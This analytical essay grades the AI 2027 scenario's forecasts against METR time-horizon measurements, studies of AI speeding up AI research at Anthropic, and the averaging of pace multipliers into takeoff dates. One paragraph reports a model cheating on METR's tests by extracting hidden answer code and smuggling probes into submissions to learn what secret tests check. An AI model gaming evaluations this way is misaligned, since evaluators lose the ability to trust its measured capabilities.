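Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate, a doubling every 4.5 months from 15 minutes in March 2025, is exponential growth. In their faster, "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The next table applies both versions to the same starting point.

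| 80% time horizon | Months needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 1 working day (8 hours) | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 1 working week (40 hours) | 33 | 24 |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 42 | 28 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 58 | 34 |
| No limit | Never | 45 |

The two curves reach one-hour tasks within two weeks of each other, so the results for 2025 can't show which is right. Their dates for tasks that take a working year are two years apart, so AI could have matched the forecast in 2025 and still be on course to miss the scenario's dates by years.

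The case for the upward bend is that long tasks require many of the same skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires learning to plan, test and recover from mistakes. An AI that could do everything people do would also have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In AI 2027's model, AI also speeds up AI research, which bends the curve further.

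There is little evidence for the bend. METR compared several curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days on METR's newer tests, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This could be the start of a bend or a single shift to a faster exponential.

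*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, each doubling in length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This counts against the idea that each doubling is easier than the last, at least for the lengths METR can test. It provides little evidence about projects lasting months, where the idea is most plausible.

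### titotal's critique

The best-known criticism of the curve came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the timelines model, which is only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique argues that the superexponential curve has little justification.

One concern is that the curve given by the formula above becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, regardless of how capable AI is at the start. A model that began at one minute instead of 15 would reach an unlimited horizon on the same day if its first doubling also took 4.5 months. The date depends entirely on the assumed length of the first doubling and the assumed 10% reduction, and nobody has measured the reduction.

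titotal wrote most of the critique before 8 June 2025, when Lifland updated the model. The update dealt with some of the objections, but titotal thought that most still stood. Lifland checked the article for errors before publication, and titotal described the team as open to criticism and helpful. The team's defence was that even a flawed model was worth publishing, because it showed where the dates came from and gave critics something to improve.

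Other readers were divided. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the curve, and its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal demands too close a match between the model and past data. That is a fair point, since a forecast that a trend will change always fits the past less well than a forecast that it will continue. But the case for the change then has to rest on something other than the fit to past data, and AI 2027's authors offered mostly intuition.

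### One measurement, two scores

Runs of AI 2027's model use different assumptions and so produce different curves. In some runs, the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. To grade the forecast, AI Futures Project picked a central run from this group and got a pace of 1.04. The graph it had originally shared mistakenly showed a steeper curve, which gave 0.66. In its written assessment, AI Futures Project admits the error, links to a corrected graph of both curves and reports both scores, but doesn't explain how the error happened or credit anyone with finding it.

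The scores differ because the two curves give different dates for the level AI had reached by the end of 2025, about nine months after publication. In the central run, that level was due about 9.4 months after publication, in mid-January 2026, so AI reached it two weeks early, a pace of 1.04. In the faulty graph, it was due after about 5.9 months, at the end of September 2025, so AI was three months late, a pace of 0.66.

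The graph had already misled people by then. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo called it strong evidence against AI 2027. He had read from a graph that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and he correctly doubted that any model would get there in time. But the parameters in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement give only a little over an hour for December. The scenario's own pace is faster than those parameters imply, which may explain part of the gap, but anyone who trusted the graph would have thought the forecast was doing much worse than it was.

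The graph is the fairer standard for judging what the authors told the public, but its drawing mistake doesn't reflect their beliefs about AI, so the central run is fairer for judging their model. AI Futures Project says that if it had used its newer model in April 2025, the score would have been between the graph's score and the central run's.

### How a new test suite affected the score

The April 2025 forecast was for METR's original set of tasks, but METR replaced that set in January 2026, shortly before the grading. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that agents could cheat on.

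The new tasks made progress look faster. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. AI Futures Project adjusted for the new suite before calculating the 1.04 to avoid counting some of the change in the test as progress in AI.

How much the change matters depends on which later model is compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when AI 2027 came out. By GPT-5, the 50% horizon had grown 2.5-fold on the old tasks and 3.6-fold on the new ones. By Claude Opus 4.5, it had grown 5.2-fold on the old tasks and 5.3-fold on the new ones.

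The 80% horizon on the old tasks gives a much lower score than 1.04. It rose from 15 minutes in March to 27 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, about eight months later. Even the slower curve in the table above passes 27 minutes after about four months, so by this measure progress was at most half as fast as forecast. The score of 1.04 therefore probably depends heavily on GPT-5.2, a strong model that OpenAI released in December and METR added to its tracker on 4 February 2026.

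The measurements are also too imprecise to justify a score with two decimal places. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new tasks is 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans about two doublings, or nine months of progress at the forecast rate, whereas the central run and the faulty graph are less than four months apart. In March 2026, after the grading, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. The data show at most that AI was roughly on schedule by this measure, and it may have been well behind.

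### Where measurement stands now

The forecast for 2026 is harder to meet. AI Futures Project reports that its central run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of that year. If the run's horizon was one or two hours at the end of 2025, it has to double six or seven times in 12 months, or at least once every two months. The fastest trend METR has measured is a doubling every three months.

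The authors' newer model includes a second curve, which they adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed. It reaches a task length of about a year by the end of 2026, roughly 17 times the first curve's three weeks. Both curves represent the same scenario, so a grader could find AI close to one and far behind the other.

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. On METR's fastest trend, that horizon would double about three more times by December, to roughly 32 hours, or four working days, which is still well short of three weeks.

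It will be hard to know whether this happens, because METR needs tasks that a model can't do to find its limit, and its tests have too few of these for the best models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with an estimate of 12 hours and a range from 5 to 66. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

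Another problem is that models can cheat. A model that finds the answers may be very capable, but its score no longer measures how long a task it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests were checking. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures.

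On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

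In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish. This leaves a gap in the evidence at the point where AI 2027's story speeds up, because automating research takes judgement about what to try as well as the ability to write code.

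### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argued on the same day as METR's update that the horizon curves, including AI 2027's, badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released about their own employees' use of agents. He calculates that agents succeed at these real tasks 80% of the time only if the work would take a person no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

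He compares these figures with estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. He finds that the original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high, and that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the scenario would predict.

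OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for longer tasks, which allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the first two rows, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
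| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October equals Naam's figure, but the match is partly luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one comes from extending a line through two points far beyond the data. In the last two rows, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the horizon at 80% hardly grew. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam's case for slow progress depends on using the 80% success rate, which AI 2027 also chose.

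Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people new to the code, while a company's estimates are for staff who know it well. Naam accepts that this alone could account for a factor of up to ten. Removing the full factor of ten would shrink the gap from 33 to about 3 at OpenAI and from 41 to about 4 at Google, but nobody knows the right correction for these particular tasks.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the average will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to tell whether its gap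 is growing. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. A factor of 3 would mean a delay of about six months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, the benchmark can't be used to predict when coding will be automated. Four months of data from one company, with changing tasks, aren't enough to show whether the gap is growing.

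Naam's figures make the score of 1.04 much weaker evidence that the Superhuman Coder is on schedule. They don't change the score itself, because AI 2027 forecast horizons on METR's type of task, and Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 expected real work to be harder. An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be very useful if its work is quick to check. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

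## Scoring the speed-up of AI research

AI R&D uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research, scored lowest of the categories that AI 2027's authors graded in February 2026, with a pace of 0.17. Nine months later, they concluded that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside.

### How a coding speed-up shrinks

A 2x uplift could mean that programmers write code twice as fast, that each researcher gets twice as much done, or that AI as a whole improves twice as fast. These are very different claims because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and research needs computing power as well as people.

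Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI doubles its speed. The coding now takes 0.2 weeks and everything else still takes 0.6, so the researcher finishes a week's work in 0.8 weeks. But researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, and the company has no more chips for experiments than before. The Cobb-Douglas model, a simple economic formula, can represent this limit. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress (the discovery of better ways to train and run models) rises with the square root of labour. Better algorithms also account for only half of overall progress. The other half comes from training on more chips, which continues at its old speed.

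| What speeds up | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Assumed | 2x |
| Output per researcher | 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) | 1.25x |
| Algorithmic progress | √1.25 | 1.12x |
| Overall AI progress | 0.5 × 1.12 + 0.5 | 1.06x |

In this example, doubling coding speed makes AI improve only 6% faster. If chips were so scarce that extra labour was useless, the gain would be zero.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the same kind of calculation in reverse. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress on their own. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty and squares it, so AI must make researchers 4 to 9 times as fast. Her best guess is about 10 times for a company that has already kept up this pace for months. Faster research uses up the easy improvements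 sooner, and hiring people at the old rate no longer makes up for that, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because more people get in each other's way.

### The scenario's figures

The uplift figures in AI 2027 cover only algorithmic progress. The table's last column converts them into overall progress, half of which AI 2027 attributes to algorithms.

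| Date in the story | Model | Uplift in algorithmic progress | Implied speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| End of 2026 | Later versions of Agent-1 | 1.9x | 1.45x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 2.5x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50x | About 25x |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder by March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but the bottleneck means its algorithms improve only four times as fast. The large increases come later, when AI also becomes good at choosing which experiments to run. A grade for the end of 2025 therefore covers the period when the predicted speed-up grows most slowly, so small errors in the estimated speed-up shift progress by many months on the predicted timeline.

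### The trial that moved the starting point

In July 2025, three months after the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial of AI coding tools. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which would take no more than a few hours. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

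The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which corresponds to a coding uplift of 0.84x. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial doesn't show that AI was slowing down research at AI companies. Its sixteen participants were hard for AI to help because they were working on code they knew extremely well, while AI researchers write a lot of new, throwaway code. But the gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured was a serious problem for anyone estimating uplift, because most of the available evidence was people's impressions.

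AI Futures Project lowered its starting value for uplift because of this trial. In a reply to a reader, it explained that it hadn't known about the trial when it wrote the scenario. With the lower starting value, uplift at the end of 2025 was only at about the level where the scenario began. AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh.

The grade is too harsh as a measure of how fast uplift grew in 2025, but it seems fair for the published forecast. In the story, the level of uplift determines how quickly the next model arrives, so an AI industry that starts with less uplift takes longer to reach every later milestone, even if uplift grows as fast as predicted.

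Steve Newman, who writes about AI, took the 17% figure to mean that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland replied that progress was 17% slower than predicted, and Kokotajlo warned against concluding that progress was only 17% as fast as expected.

The scoring method shows that the 17% is a pace multiplier, so Lifland's "17% slower" was probably a slip. A pace multiplier of 0.17 means that uplift took nine months to reach a level that it reaches in about six weeks in the story, by mid-May 2025. That fits the lowered starting value. If progress had been 17% slower, the multiplier would have been 0.83, and uplift would have matched the story's level for mid-November, which would be a good score. Newman's version can't be right either, because 17% of 1.5x is about 0.26x, which would mean that AI was slowing research to about a quarter of its normal speed. Kokotajlo's caution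 still holds for the growth in uplift, as opposed to its level.

### What surveys and a second trial add

METR repeated its developer study with newer tools and found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR (2026) also points out that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is a poor measure of speed.

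Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In surveys of Anthropic employees cited by Lifland and colleagues, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. The company also surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in depth. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the engineers could hand over at most 20% of their tasks completely, mainly the tedious ones.

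Lifland and colleagues track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. It grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. They expect that employees exaggerate the uplift, but argue that constant exaggeration wouldn't create a rising trend.

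METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how large the exaggeration could be. The developers in it believed they were working at 1.25x speed but were actually at 0.84x, so they overestimated by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same proportion, their 4x becomes 2.7x. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a lower estimate of 2x for coding. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who estimates uplift, put the speed-up of all AI research labour at 1.7x. By the square-root rule, algorithms would then improve 1.3 times as fast, and AI overall only 1.15 times as fast.

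Counting code suggests a larger speed-up. Anthropic found that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. That spring, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much. Most outside estimates up to August were that research labour had sped up but overall progress hardly had.

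### METR's study inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study that contradicted this view. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

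Most of the METR staff who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They are highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

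The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on choices in the analysis. METR got only 1.4x when it included models from every developer. It considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than other companies do.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The newsletter thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

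METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which leaves better algorithms, better data or more efficient use of chips. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The study therefore doesn't show that AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2025 was right, because the speed-up METR attributed to AI came mainly in the following year.

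Anthropic staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up she thinks is necessary. The match is less impressive than it looks, because she thinks the necessary speed-up could be substantially higher or lower, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Staff also told METR that AI was mainly assisting people and could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

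METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR said the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to determine exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

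Anthropic's earlier public statements show why outside access was useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic also wrote there that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

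The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the November study shows that Anthropic has met the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. In its stock-market filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" that definition.

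### Could something else explain the faster progress?

The AECI trend shows that Anthropic sped up, but not why. The best public argument against AI as the cause is nostalgebraist's November 2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Epoch AI's index for the best models in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

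Anthropic's scores rose in a roughly straight line until late 2025, then began rising about twice as fast, again in a roughly straight line. OpenAI's scores had a single speed-up of similar size in 2024. Agents weren't yet good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's, a year later, shouldn't have the same cause.

This explanation fits some of METR's results. The lower figure of 1.4x for all developers is about what you would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up, and METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high. OpenAI's example also weakens Cotra's argument that a faster pace can last only with ever more help from AI, because OpenAI kept up its new pace through a period when agents could do much less.

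METR had information that nostalgebraist lacks, including data on reinforcement learning, algorithmic efficiency and which staff had contributed what. METR's 80% therefore deserves some weight, though it is still a guess. METR accepts that other causes were important at the start, so the disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. The evidence that could resolve it is mostly in the redacted pages.

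dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and suggests a mixture. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, Anthropic's previous best, so its arrival could have produced a one-off jump. A jump alone doesn't fit the later models, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. dprkay also notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

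These estimates all treat each point on the index as the same amount of progress. On METR's trend, Anthropic's score now rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If points at the top of the scale have become easier to gain, perhaps because companies train heavily on the kind of checkable tasks used in benchmarks, progress would appear to have sped up even if it hadn't. The index could also understate progress. METR mentions evidence that AECI sometimes grew more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

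### From twice as fast to five months ahead

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from the study in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. This follows fairly directly from METR's two main numbers, a doubling of speed and AI's 80% share of the extra speed. If the causes add, AI's speed-up is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8x. If they multiply, it is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x. Using the measured 1.9x instead of a doubling gives 1.72x if they add and 1.67x if they multiply.

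The authors then compared 1.7x with the scenario and found that reality was five months ahead. Comparing it directly with the scenario's uplift of 1.9x at the end of 2026 would make reality look behind, but 1.9x is for algorithms alone, while 1.7x is for overall progress. With the growth in chips unchanged and algorithms contributing half of overall progress, algorithmic progress has to run at 2.4x for overall progress to run at 1.7x. The scenario passes 2.4x around the turn of 2027, when Agent-2 replaces Agent-1.

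This simple conversion puts reality about two months ahead of the story, less than half the lead the authors claim. Part of the difference may come from the baselines. METR compares Anthropic's speed with its own past speed, while AI 2027 compares a company's speed with what it would manage at the same moment without AI. If the easy improvements are gone, a company without AI would now be slower than it used to be, so the same real speed would count as a higher uplift by AI 2027's measure.

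With a five-month lead, reality matches April 2027 in the story, when uplift is at least 4x. Progress at 2.4 times the historical speed would count as a 4x uplift only if Anthropic without AI would improve its algorithms at 60% of its old speed. That is possible, but nobody has measured Anthropic's speed without AI.

The result also depends on which estimate of the acceleration is right. The next table applies the simple conversion to several estimates, with 80% of the extra speed attributed to AI in every case except the authors' own 1.7x.

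| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Overall speed-up due to AI | Equivalent algorithmic uplift | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, the low figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.24x | 1.5x | Early 2026 |
| 1.4x, METR's result with all developers | 1.32x | 1.6x | Mid-2026 |
| 1.63x, dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.5x | 2x | End of 2026 |
| About 2x, as converted by the authors | 1.7x | 2.4x | Turn of 2027 |
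| 3x, the high figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 2.6x | 4.2x | Spring 2027 |

METR's range is therefore consistent with progress anywhere from most of a year behind the story to about five months ahead of it. The central estimate is slightly ahead, which is a big change from a pace of 0.17. This also surprised Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In August, even his forecast, the fastest of their model-based ones, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. They published the new estimate five days after METR's report and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

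Other estimates had come closer. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, but Anthropic estimated at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the study.

The authors also ran their model with a second assumption, that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026. The simple conversion turns that into an algorithmic uplift of 1.4x, which is below the story's level for early 2026. Real uplift would then have gone from several months behind the story to slightly ahead of it in half a year. Uplift may have grown that fast, since Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity gains doubled within a few months. But an error in either estimate would produce the same apparent leap, and even less public evidence supports the May estimate than the November one.

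## Combining the scores into one pace and a date

AI Futures Project estimates that AI progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in AI 2027. This figure is an average of 15 pace multipliers, and other ways of averaging them give up to 84%. The project calculates that if the rest of the scenario also ran at 65% speed, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

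### How 15 predictions become 65%

AI Futures Project sorts the predictions into categories, calculates a pace for each category, and averages those paces. It displays combined results from 58% to 66%, so "roughly 65%" is near the top of that range. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions (47% of the average) are about computing power, which grew nearly on schedule. AI Futures Project wanted compute to count for less, because most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute, and it can track capabilities directly.

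Cotra's "bio anchors", an earlier forecast of when AI would become transformative, is a good precedent for this worry. A reader of AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong quoted a retrospective on it. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend on training and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. That error was enough to throw off the whole forecast, even though a grader who averaged the scores for her inputs would have given her a good score.

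A critic could still defend the direct average. Outsiders can estimate chips and power from company disclosures, but AI R&D uplift is largely a guess, and averaging by category gives that guess as much weight as all seven compute predictions together. AI Futures Project also explained its choice of weights in the grading, when it already knew the results.

The categories are the better choice, though, because the seven compute predictions overlap. A company that buys more chips also uses more power and spends more money, so one success is counted several times. The choice doesn't look self-serving either, since different weights gave the more flattering figure of 84%.

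### What happens without each category

The next table is reconstructed from figures the authors published in their text and comments, not copied from their spreadsheet. It assumes five categories. The uplift and money figures come directly from the authors. The time-horizon figure averages their two scores, 0.66 for the faulty graph and 1.04 for the central run. The benchmark figure averages 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.73 for OSWorld. The compute figure is the value needed to bring the direct average to 75%.

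| Category | Predictions | Pace | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D uplift | 2 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Benchmarks | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Revenue and valuation | 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Time horizon | 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Compute | 7 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| All five | 15 | 0.65 | |

The five categories average 0.65, which is an independent check on the reconstruction because it used only the 75%. The median fits too. Of the eight values outside compute, six are below 0.84 and two are above, so a median of 0.84 requires one compute prediction below 0.84, one at it and five above. That matches AI Futures Project's description of compute as mostly on pace except for the largest training run. The reconstruction doesn't explain the lower end of the published range, 58%, since counting only the faulty graph's time-horizon score still gives an average of 61%.

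Uplift has by far the largest effect. Removing it raises the pace to 0.77, while removing any other category changes the average by less than a tenth. Lifland and colleagues explained in August 2026 that they had graded both uplift predictions with the same estimate, so one uncertain number determines a fifth of the result.

Redrawing the categories changes the result much less. Merging time horizons with the other benchmarks gives 0.64, and treating revenue and valuation as separate categories gives 0.67.

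The kind of average matters more. AI Futures Project averages speeds, but the goal is a date, and the time needed to reach a milestone is proportional to one divided by the speed. At uplift's pace of 0.17, progress takes almost six times as long as predicted. Averaging times instead of speeds gives an overall pace of 0.43. Nearly all of the difference again comes from uplift, since the other four categories give 0.77 when averaging speeds and 0.71 when averaging times. Averaging times would make sense if the slowest ingredient limited the takeoff, which depends most on faster AI research. But uplift's 0.17 mostly reflects a starting value that was too high, so it is a poor guide to how long later gains will take.

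A pace of 65% also doesn't mean the predictions were 65% accurate. A multiplier of 2 would be a bad miss, but it would raise the average. One prediction at 1.5 and another at 0.5 average to a perfect 1, although both are wrong. In the reconstruction, revenue arriving early partly cancels out the $500 billion valuation arriving late.

### From a pace to a date

To get a date, the authors divide the story's timetable by the pace. The takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65:

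start: 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32.3 months, or December 2027

end: 33 ÷ 0.65 = 50.8 months, or June 2029

The next table repeats the calculation for other published figures. AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure in a preliminary update in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues gave the 70–90% range in August.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Bottom of the February range | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
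| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.70 | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 0.75 | July update | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The dates in "late-2027 to mid-2029" are the beginning and end of one predicted takeoff, which lasts about 18 months instead of 12. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's grading mistook them for a margin of error and praised the grading for giving "a range, not a date" for full coding automation. The range doesn't include the uncertainty about when the takeoff starts. Leaving out one category at a time moves the start to as early as July 2027 (without uplift) or as late as April 2028 (without compute).

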